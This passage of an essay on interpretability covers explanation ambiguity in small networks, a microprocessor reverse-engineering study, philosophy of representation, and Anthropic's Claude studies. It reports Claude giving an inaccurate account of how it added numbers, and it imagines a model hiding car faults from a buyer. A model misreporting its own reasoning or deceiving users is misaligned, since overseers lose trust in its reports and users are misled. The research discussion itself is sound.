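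These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many researchers wouldn't consider a circuit with one extra neuron a real rival. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so matching the network on all of them is a weak test of an explanation. But two different algorithms still matched the same network perfectly, and grouping similar explanations together wouldn't solve that problem.

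It is less clear whether this ambiguity would remain in a language model. The researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to do more tasks at once, at least up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model does a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but its huge number of parts might have the opposite effect.

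Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and it isn't clear why a network should contain the circuit with the fewest neurons. A stricter version of causal abstraction might help more by requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. This would count against the interpretation that the all-at-once adder first combines x and y, if researchers also had to say where the combining takes place.

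Some researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that, in the dispute about the patching illusion, one defence of the criticised method was that its explanations still let people predict and control what a network does. That standard is reasonable for changing a model's behaviour. It is less helpful for finding out whether the model planned a word, because two algorithms could be equally useful even if only one of them includes a plan.

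### The microprocessor experiment

Nobody can tell which of the 45,543 explanations is correct, because the XOR network learned its weights. To test whether a method gives correct answers, researchers need a system they already understand, such as the hand-built adders. Networks with random weights also qualify in a way, because any method that finds a learned algorithm in one must be wrong.

A much larger test grew out of a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist would collect a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each, and report that the transistor is necessary for a normal sound. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this sort of research on a chip.

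Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor family behind the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Other people had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that reproduces the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied the chip starting up each game and drawing it on the screen.

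Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
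|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | There is one physical type, wired up in different ways |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped only one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | Those examined had no direct connection with it |
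| Correlating 64 transistors | Pairs were almost unrelated, but the group was strongly coordinated | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some correct connections between parts, and some missing ones | For instance, one store affects the registers in every game, but the method missed this in Pitfall |
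| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The transistor removals show most clearly how a sound experiment can suggest a false role. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for either of the other two games. A researcher could report and replicate this result and still be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because that label depends on which three behaviours the researcher chose to compare. The transistor might belong to an adder that the other two games did not need while starting up.

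The last method worked better than the others because it recovered signals that matter to how the chip works. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists often treat such a match as a sign that the brain "cares about" a variable. The variable did matter in the chip, but knowing that didn't reveal how the processor adds two numbers or selects the next instruction.

### Objections to the comparison

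A method might fail on a 6502 and work on a brain, or the reverse, because the two differ in several ways. Removing a single transistor stopped every game from running in 44% of cases, whereas most animals can lose a neuron without any visible effect. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor. A small team of engineers designed the chip, while the brain evolved.

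Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that most of them should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small and deterministic, it has one kind of component, and they could record or damage any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains. Their argument is persuasive for methods that search for structure in large recordings, but less so for experiments in general, since they used hardly any of the experimental control that physiologists rely on.

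The dot task, for example, varies the strength of the motion and keeps most other things the same. Starting up a video game uses much of the processor at once, and the three games differ in many ways. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. They also suggest that someone who already suspected the chip had an adder could look for it by controlling the inputs and outputs of one region. On this reading, the experiment shows what happens when researchers have plenty of data but no specific hypothesis, so it doesn't show that a good hypothesis would have failed.

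Critics can also ask what would have counted as success. Jonas and Kording compared their results with the account in an engineering textbook, which is a sensible but inexact standard. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes a stricter test based on Lazebnik's idea of fixing a radio. Someone who claims to understand a system should be able to say how to change its behaviour with as few interventions as possible. They must work from a short description of the system, so that they can't store a complete copy and try every change.

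The first adding network shows how this could separate two explanations. If the network computes x + y first, one change should be enough to double the contribution of x and y together, and changing how the network computes h₁ does this. If it computes y + z first, one change should be enough to double the contribution of y and z, but this takes two changes, one for each hidden number.

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general procedure can pass their test for every system, even with complete knowledge of how each part works and how the parts are connected. But this result covers a very broad class of computing systems, and they show that some simple systems in the class can be reverse engineered. A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of steps on numbers of limited precision, so a search through the possibilities would eventually end, though it might take far too long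 to be useful.

### What complete access leaves open

Complete access removed several problems that physiologists face. Jonas and Kording could rule out unrecorded transistors as the cause of an effect, and they had a wiring diagram detailed enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour exactly. Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in their XOR network. But in both cases, the data didn't specify which variables an explanation should mention. A simulator can predict every voltage in a processor without identifying any registers, so somebody has to propose the concept of a register before an experiment can test it.

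Access to a model's internals does make some of the missing tests easier to run. A researcher who thinks that a model tracks who was named first can repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights, test the map on names that weren't used to fit it, and run the search again with a rival algorithm. An explanation that passes these tests is not the product of the kind of map that scored 100% on a model that had learned no English, though an untested algorithm might still fit equally well.

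Choosing the rival algorithms is the hardest part, because they should explain the same behaviour but predict different results after some intervention. The two addition algorithms do, and a single interchange was enough to distinguish them in the first network. In the network that adds everything at once, the same experiment supported both, so a researcher who had tested only one would have reported a perfect score for it.

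## What makes a state about something

Researchers know the algorithm of the small network that computes x + y before adding z, but they can't tell from it what the numbers are about. The numbers could count apples in three baskets or goals in three matches, and the network would compute the same sums. Philosophers call the thing a state is about the state's content. The claim that a cell stands for motion, or a feature for deception, is a claim about content. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?* that no recording can establish such a claim by itself.

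### A retina that responds to pressure

Physiologists usually find out what a cell represents by testing rival descriptions and choosing the one that best predicts its firing. If a cell fires when a volunteer sees a face, it might represent faces, oval shapes or noses, so the experimenter also shows noses on their own and ovals that aren't faces.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein apply this method to retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Neuroscientists agree that these cells represent light. But people also see spots of light when they press on an eyeball, which suggests that pressure makes the cells fire too. "Light and pressure" therefore predicts the firing better than "light" does, so by the usual method the cells should represent light and pressure. Neuroscientists find this conclusion absurd because they believe the eye is adapted for seeing. They treat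 the response to pressure as a misrepresentation, in which the cell fires as if there were light when there is none.

Allowing for errors makes it much harder to settle what a state is about in other cases. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires only for long, rope-like shapes. A scientist who thinks such cells help animals avoid danger may say that the cell represents snakes and misrepresents a garden hose. Another who thinks the visual cortex describes the scene may say that the cell represents elongated objects and is right about the hose. Both scientists expect the same spikes whatever object the animal sees.

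Behaviour doesn't always show what a state is about. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves towards whichever receptor is active. Its behaviour is equally consistent with the receptors' activity meaning "light" and with it meaning "light or touch". Suppose its ancestors' food tended to be near well-lit places, and nothing similar explains why it would move towards a touch. Then the receptors are for detecting light, and their response to touch is a side effect.

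### Whether the argument needs evolution

The retina example is a little unfair to the usual method. Someone who thinks the cells represent light can add that pressure triggers them mechanically, and so predict the same firing as the rival view. The data then fit both views equally well, which is enough for the argument even though they don't favour the absurd one.

One way to break the tie without evolution might be to consider how often each cause occurs. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe evidence for representation along four dimensions. A response is sensitive to a feature if someone could infer the feature from it, and specific if the feature explains most of the variation in the response. It is invariant if other features make no further difference, and functional if later processing uses it. Three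 of these have formulas. If s is the feature of interest, n is another feature and r is the response, then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

H measures uncertainty about a quantity, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "once s is known".

Suppose a cell fires whenever there is light in its part of the view or pressure on the eye, and never otherwise. Light is present half the time, independently of pressure.

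| | Everyday life | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| How often there is pressure | 0.1% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Sensitivity to light | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Specificity to light | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Invariance to pressure | 0 | 0 |

The cell is an almost perfect light detector in everyday life by two of the measures. Its invariance is zero in both everyday and laboratory settings, because pressure accounts for all the variation in firing that light doesn't explain. Preferring the everyday figures requires a reason to ignore the laboratory ones, and the obvious reason, that the eye does its job in everyday life, is a claim about function. Pohl and colleagues point out that everyday conditions aren't always more informative. If apples redden as they ripen, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone tests a variety that stays green when ripe.

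How often something triggers an alarm is a particularly bad guide to what the alarm is about. If an animal uses 1 unit of energy fleeing from a hose and loses 1,000 by ignoring a snake, fleeing saves energy on average whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. A good snake detector could therefore be wrong nearly every time it fires. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Use and usability* that some creatures may benefit from a predator signal with many false alarms.

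How later processing uses a signal is a better guide to what the signal represents. When someone presses an eye, the visual system produces an experience of light, while nerves in the skin carry separate information about the touch. That is a good reason to say the retinal response mistakenly represents light, and it doesn't depend on how the eye evolved. So Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein are right that responses alone can't determine what a signal represents, but we don't always need evolution to determine it. We do need it for the sea creature, unless we accept that there is no fact about whether its receptors represent touch.

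Even the creature's evolutionary history may not settle what its receptors represent. Its ancestors approached light and found food, so the receptors might represent either one. Natural selection couldn't favour one over the other while light and food went together. The same problem arises with a real animal, the frog. Cells in a visual area of its brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and help to trigger its attack on prey. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have known this for decades and still disagree about whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects".

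Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accept that no clear-cut method exists for finding out a system's function. They suggest studying evolutionary changes and how animals respond when their environment changes, and they warn against inventing stories about what a trait evolved to do. Such research might show that approaching a touch never helped the sea creature's ancestors. But it couldn't separate the role of light from that of food if no ancestor ever met one without the other.

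### Five answers to what fixes content

Some researchers count any state as a representation of whatever it carries information about. On this view, heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input. Baker and colleagues think this broad usage suits engineers who want to compare the layers of a network without arguing over what "representation" means. But on this view, a state can't misrepresent anything. People sometimes see a face in an electric socket. If the same cells fire for faces and sockets, they carry information about the category "face or socket", so firing for a socket doesn't count as an error. The view also gives each state too many contents. A cell that responds to an edge in an image carries information about the edge, the boundary between two objects and part of a texture.

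Requiring the system to use the information rules out many of these states, including some from which an outside decoder could extract it. This requirement also allows for error. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, some state inside the robot has caused a movement that would have suited an object there. Baker and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from misuse. For example, people who put on glasses that flip their view at first reach to the wrong side of things. Their visual system still has the information they need, but their movements don't yet depend on it in the right way.

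What a state represents depends on which system uses it. When a baby feels distressed and cries, the baby's internal state may represent only its own condition. If we treat the baby and its parent as one system, the same state represents a need for help.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske tie a state's content to its function, meaning the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If a cell exists because its firing helped animals escape from snakes, then it represents snakes, and it is in error when a hose sets it off, even if that happens often. This is the clearest account of error, but it has trouble with recent skills such as reading. An area of the human visual cortex responds to written words, but writing is too new for the area to have evolved for reading. Baker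 and colleagues mention the idea that it evolved for faces and objects and that the brain later reused it. On this account, the area can now represent words only if learning, as well as evolution, can create functions.

A map has content partly because it resembles a place. Its points correspond to locations, and the relations between the points match those between the locations. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* uses the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski's four conditions for this kind of representation. The structure must resemble its target, and the resemblance must guide the system's actions. The resemblance must be able to guide them even when the system is not in contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect errors. The usual example in the brain is the rat's hippocampus, where different cells fire when the rat is in different places.

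Resemblance explains how a map can be wrong in one detail and right in the rest, but not why it is a map of one place rather than another, since a floor plan fits every house with the same layout. Facchin also argues that nobody has observed neural activity that meets the conditions, whether in single cells, maps across the cortex or the patterns of a whole population.

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content depends partly on what researchers want to explain. In her view, a theory can describe a mechanism fully in causal and mathematical terms. Researchers then add content as a gloss that connects the mechanism to an ability such as seeing or catching prey. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* similarly suggests that talk of representation lets scientists understand one thing through the structure of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism is an ancient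 Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, by referring to an irregularity in the Moon's motion. This helps them work out what the pin does, whether or not it represents the Moon in some deeper sense.

On this view, "snake" may suit a biologist explaining survival, and "elongated object" may suit one explaining vision. Either description still has to fit what causes the cell to fire and what its firing causes. But explanatory convenience is a poor standard for deciding whether to trust a system. A person buying a car from a language model wants to know whether the model is misleading them, and learning that "deception" is one useful way to describe its activations doesn't answer that question.

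### What scientists mean by "representation"

Scientists might have a clear working idea of representation even if philosophers disagree about the theory. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to find out. They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. Among the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers whose answers they analysed, an overwhelming majority in each group agreed that cognition involves representations.

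Participants read short accounts of experiments that measured the brain's response to pictures such as faces and houses. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

| What participants read about | How they answered |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area | It made very little difference |
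| An area that responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces, but for neuroscientists the difference wasn't significant |
| An area that merely correlated with faces, or that also had a role in a wider network | The role had no detectable effect on "represents" |
| An area for faces that responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house |

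On average, the scientists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the picture, but they were willing to say that it responded to the picture or processed it. Most answers to the question about representation were near the middle of the scale, so the scientists weren't split into two opposed camps. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is probably imprecise. They also suggested that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it the way a map can misrepresent a city.

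A scientist with a precise and demanding concept of representation could also be right to choose the middle of the scale. One who thinks a representation must affect behaviour would want an intervention before agreeing, and none of the accounts described one. A single response to a house might be noise. The survey can't show what scientists think about evolved function either, because its question about function concerned only the area's causal role in a network.

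Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, called it premature to conclude that the concept of representation has no legitimate role. Favela and Machery themselves later argued that the imprecision might be useful. In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Favela compares "representation" with "gene", a term that molecular and behavioural biologists may be able to use with each other because neither group insists on a strict definition. Favela would still rather get rid of "representation". Machery doubts that philosophers can repair the term, since scientists tend to ignore or alter the definitions they are given.

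The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks that scientists can use the word "representation" confidently in several ways, which the survey may have missed. She would let them keep using it for states that have little to do with mental representation, but she objects to switching between the two senses and pretending to have explained mental representation. Egan also accepts the thin, causal use, but worries that philosophers will draw conclusions from it about progress in understanding the mind.

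Krakauer is more hostile, and objects to using the word "representation" for both psychology and physiology. He points out that people with Alzheimer's disease lose mental abilities that depend on representation, so mental representation is real and needs explaining. Cao's position seems the most useful. An imprecise word does little harm when two laboratories are exchanging results, but it becomes misleading when a paper describes a feature as carrying information about deception and later calls it the model's intention to deceive.

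Pohl and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement than Favela and Machery. They believe that neuroscientists already share standards for judging claims about representation, and that their four dimensions make these standards explicit. Baker and colleagues doubt that one concept suits every field, so they ask researchers to specify whether they mean information, potential use or actual use. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some visitors said they thought of representations as states that a system uses but published work about potential use. Nobody reported the opposite. These proposals would prevent some misunderstandings, but neither would settle whether a cell represents snakes or ropes. Pohl and colleagues say their framework isn't meant to answer what a representation is.

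### Function in a trained network

A language model didn't evolve, so a theory that ties content to evolved function needs a substitute for evolution. One candidate is the training objective. Developers first train most language models to predict the next token, then usually train them further to give replies that people or automated graders prefer. But an objective applies to the whole network. It is true that a feature exists to improve prediction, just as an eye exists to help an animal reproduce, but that doesn't show what either is supposed to detect.

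The history of a network's weights can give its components specific functions. Training measures the network's error on a batch of examples and changes each weight in the direction that should reduce it. Over many steps, some components acquire their weights because a particular effect kept reducing errors. If training strengthened a component because it helped the network choose between "is" and "are", its function would be to carry information about whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Anything else it did would be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood.

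Training isn't quite natural selection, because it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. But a trained component is still there because of what it did, which is what theories of function require. This requirement also separates trained networks from random ones. Sparse autoencoders can find a feature for the word "harbour" in a network with random weights, but no training gave that feature a function, so on this theory it represents nothing.

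Biologists have to reconstruct the history of an eye, but developers can save copies of a network throughout training. A researcher could remove a component from each copy and check which errors increase. This would be good evidence about what training preserved the component for, but it wouldn't settle every dispute. If the false statements in the training data were also the ones that graders disliked, training couldn't favour "false" over "disliked" as the content of a feature, just as evolution couldn't separate light from food. A researcher could retrain the network on data that separate the two, but the retrained network would have a different history, so its features might have different functions.

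Another difficulty is that training a network on a new task can give its existing representations a new role, as Baker and colleagues mention. A feature might at first help a model predict what dishonest characters in novels say, and later help shape the model's own replies to customers. A defender of selected function could say that only recent history counts, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for organisms in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994). The feature's function would then depend on whether the later training had used it or merely left it unchanged.

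The user's purpose is a third possible source of function. A security company could identify people by their brain activity, as Baker and colleagues describe, without caring what that activity does in the brain. A bank could likewise use a model's feature as a fraud alarm. The feature would then have a function for the bank, and a false alarm would be an error by the bank's standards. But if the bank stopped using the alarm, nothing inside the model would change. For claims about what the model itself represents, the closest counterpart to evolution is the history of the model's weights, though it often leaves more than one answer open.

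### Criteria for representation and belief

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding avoids some of these problems by proposing testable conditions for representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), she requires that a model's activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information for its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property.

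Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which a model has to choose "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. The criteria would apply as follows:

- **Information.** A probe can tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, including in sentences it wasn't trained on.
- **Use.** When a researcher removes this information, the model more often chooses the wrong verb.
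- **Misrepresentation.** When the researcher changes the activations so that the probe classifies "keys" as singular, the model chooses "is".

Natural mistakes would be further evidence. If the model writes "The key to the cabinets are" and the probe indicates a plural subject, the model has probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe correctly indicates a singular subject, the mistake probably happened later, which is misuse in Baker and colleagues' sense.

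Somebody still has to propose the property that these tests check. "Plural" and "takes 'are'" would both pass on most sentences. The researcher could separate them with "you", which takes "are" even when it refers to one person. The tests could not rule out a rival that gives the same results as the proposed property every time, as with the rope and the snake.

Representing a claim also falls short of believing it, since a model can represent what a character in a story thinks. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like state, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose a researcher has a method for reading, from a model's activations, how strongly it believes a statement, and applies it to "This car's brakes are worn":

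| Criterion | What the researcher would look for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | When the model has been given the mechanic's report, the method usually gives high scores to true statements about the car and low scores to false ones |
| Coherence | If "the brakes are worn" scores 0.9, "the brakes are not worn" scores about 0.1, and "the brakes and tyres are worn" scores no more than 0.9 |
| Uniformity | The same method works for statements about chemistry or history |
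| Use | When the researcher lowers the score for worn brakes, the model stops advising a repair |

Accuracy has to allow for some false beliefs, because otherwise a model could never be mistaken, and it is a reasonable demand only for subjects the model has had a chance to learn about. Coherence also has to allow for some inconsistency, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly consistent either. Some earlier methods had trouble with uniformity, because probes that separated true from false statements in one set of examples failed on others.

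Use is the hardest criterion to test well. Lowering the score might stop the model from saying "worn" without changing anything it treats as true, so the researcher could repeat the test with different goals. Lowering the score should stop the model from recommending a repair when it is helping the buyer, and from steering the conversation away from the brakes when it is trying to hide faults from the buyer. If the state merely promoted the word "worn", there would be no obvious reason to expect the second effect.

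The same test could help show whether a model playing a flat-earther has its own belief about the Earth's shape. The character's view should affect what the model writes as that character. If the model also had its own belief, a separate state should keep affecting its answers outside the role, such as when someone asks it to plan a flight across the Pacific. If researchers found only states that changed with each character, they would have little reason to attribute a belief to the model apart from its roles.

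## Claims about thinking in language models, examined step by step

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have reported that its Claude models plan rhymes, sometimes notice concepts that an experimenter has planted in their activations, and keep information in something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious thought. Each claim rests on interventions as well as recordings, which together give stronger evidence than a probe could. But Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models and have to try the methods on others.

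### Drawing an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. It uses a replacement model, which approximates the original's computation using parts that people can name. The replacement model has 30 million features in place of the neurons in the original's feed-forward blocks. The researchers train these features much as they would train a sparse autoencoder, except that the features have to reproduce the blocks' outputs. For each prompt, they add an "error node" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also make each attention head draw on the same earlier tokens as it does in the original model.

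With the attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one is

effect = (activation of the earlier feature) × (strength of the connection on this prompt)

An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows. The researchers remove the weak arrows, name each feature after the texts on which it is active, and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to produce "Austin". Another path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude itself and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

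Lindsey and colleagues need such tests because a graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude. A graph also can't explain why an attention head drew on one token rather than another, and an important connection in one of their examples depends on such a choice. The tests have a weakness too, because the technique holds the network at the imposed values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

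The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists in some cases, but not how common it is. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a mechanism that researchers already understood. This is a sensible test of the tool, but it doesn't test Anthropic's findings about rhymes or sums.

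### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end. Early activation alone leaves doubts about whether to call this planning, and the researchers tested some of them.

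The words in between depended on the early features. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different middle that led to "habit". Steering with the early features worked only at the line break. If they merely made a word more likely, steering near the end of the line should have worked at least as well, so the timing rules out that explanation.

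The researchers also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The feature affected more than the last word, since the whole line suits its ending. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme. The suppression experiment is better evidence of what the model does without intervention.

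It is harder to say whether such a feature sets a target or favours a topic. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which a feature for the kind of animal could produce but one that fixed the exact last word shouldn't. But topic can't be the whole explanation, since "habit" has little to do with carrots and was a candidate because it sounds like "grab it".

The experiments also don't establish when the model selects the rhyming word. It might select "rabbit" at the line break and write towards it, or it might keep both candidates active, with each new word favouring the one it fits better, and select neither until the end. Suppressing "rabbit" would produce "habit" in either case. A researcher could distinguish the two procedures by leaving the features alone and forcing the model to write a middle that suits "habit". If the model had already selected "rabbit", it should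 still steer the line towards that word, but if the candidates were competing, the line should end in "habit". "Planning" describes early selection better than competition, although a poet who keeps two rhymes in mind is arguably planning too.

The result doesn't depend on one set of features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a different method of finding directions and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and they found a direction for "fight" at the start of that line. When they replaced this direction with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The two teams share several members, so this isn't an independent replication. The earlier study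 found features for planned words in only about half of its poems, either because its dictionary lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

The two parts of the label "planned word" are based on different evidence. The word comes from the texts on which a feature is active. This evidence is fairly convincing for "green", since the feature responds to that word in many contexts and even to misspellings. "Planned" is based on where the feature is active in the poem and what it does there, and only the interventions could support that part of the label.

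### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. In the attribution graph, some features respond to the rough size of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. If r is the rough estimate and d is the last digit, the model in effect computes

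answer = the number closest to r that ends in d

The number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92 is 95, so the answer is 95. This procedure works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

The labels are better supported here than in most studies of features, because Lindsey and colleagues mapped the features' responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the last-digit feature active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to represent addition rather than the appearance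 of a written sum.

However, that swap doesn't rule out the method children learn at school, in which they add the last digits and carry a 1 if the sum is ten or more. Since 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, carrying also predicts 1998. A more informative swap would use last digits that add up to 3. For 36 + 59, carrying would predict 83, because there would be no 1 to carry, while the procedure in the graph would predict 93, the number closest to 92 that ends in 3. The best evidence against carrying is that the graph has features for approximate size.

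Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the explanation was apparently wrong, unless the graph missed a separate carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition from the many human explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the adding developed because they reduced prediction errors. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this to human cases such as choice blindness, in which people sincerely explain a choice they didn't make.

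A researcher who asked the model how it added would have named the operation "carrying". The model's account correctly describes a way to add, so checking it for arithmetic mistakes wouldn't have revealed that the model used a different method.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Some self-reports might be better connected to the states they describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that conversation alone can't settle this, because genuine introspection and invention can produce the same words. His solution is concept injection, in which the experimenter puts a known state into the model and then asks about it. As Gurnee and colleagues describe the procedure, the direction for a concept such as bread is

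v = (activation just before the reply to "Tell me about bread") − (average of that activation for 100 other concepts)

The experimenter tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations, adds a multiple of v while the model runs, and asks what, if anything, it detects.

According to a summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the strongest model detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Lindsey worked on both papers, so the second isn't an outside check on the first. Even if a model raises no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. If it detects 20% of injections, dividing 20% by 3% gives a Bayes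 factor of about 7, so a report would be at least moderate evidence of an injection.

It is less clear that the model notices a thought. Adding a direction for bread can make a model write "bread" whatever the question, so naming the concept is weak evidence. It is more interesting if the model first says "yes" when asked whether it notices a thought, but an injection might make it more likely to say yes to anything. Trials without an injection can't test for that. The experimenter has to inject the concept and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no, such as whether people can breathe under water.

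Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection experiment in large open-source models. They accept that the models introspect, but found that the models often detected something unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things, such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept.

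Gurnee and colleagues found a similar default. When they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although they hadn't injected one. A correct answer may therefore combine a general alarm with a separate guess, which the injected direction sometimes steers towards the right word. "Introspection" could cover both, but such an alarm is about a disturbance and doesn't represent a thought about bread as a thought about bread.

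The experimenter takes the label "bread" from the prompt used to make v, and the model then writes "bread". This agreement supports the label only as much as steering would. The report comes from the network into which the experimenter put the direction, not from a separate observer who examined the same state, and the network learned the word from the same training text that gave the direction its meaning.

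An experimenter testing the broader claim that reports can depend on internal states is looking for this connection. Concept injection establishes it in some trials, since the report changes when only the activations have changed. But this doesn't extend to ordinary self-reports. In the addition example, a researcher could alter the features for rough size and ask the model again how it got its answer. If the model still described carrying the 1, that report would not depend on how it had added, even if it could detect an injected concept.

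Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant character that later training creates, and they conclude that this training largely brings out the ability. The training might improve how the model monitors its activations, or it might just make the model more willing to answer such a question. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and depends heavily on context, which is a good reason not to treat a model's denial as evidence that a state is absent.

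### The J-space

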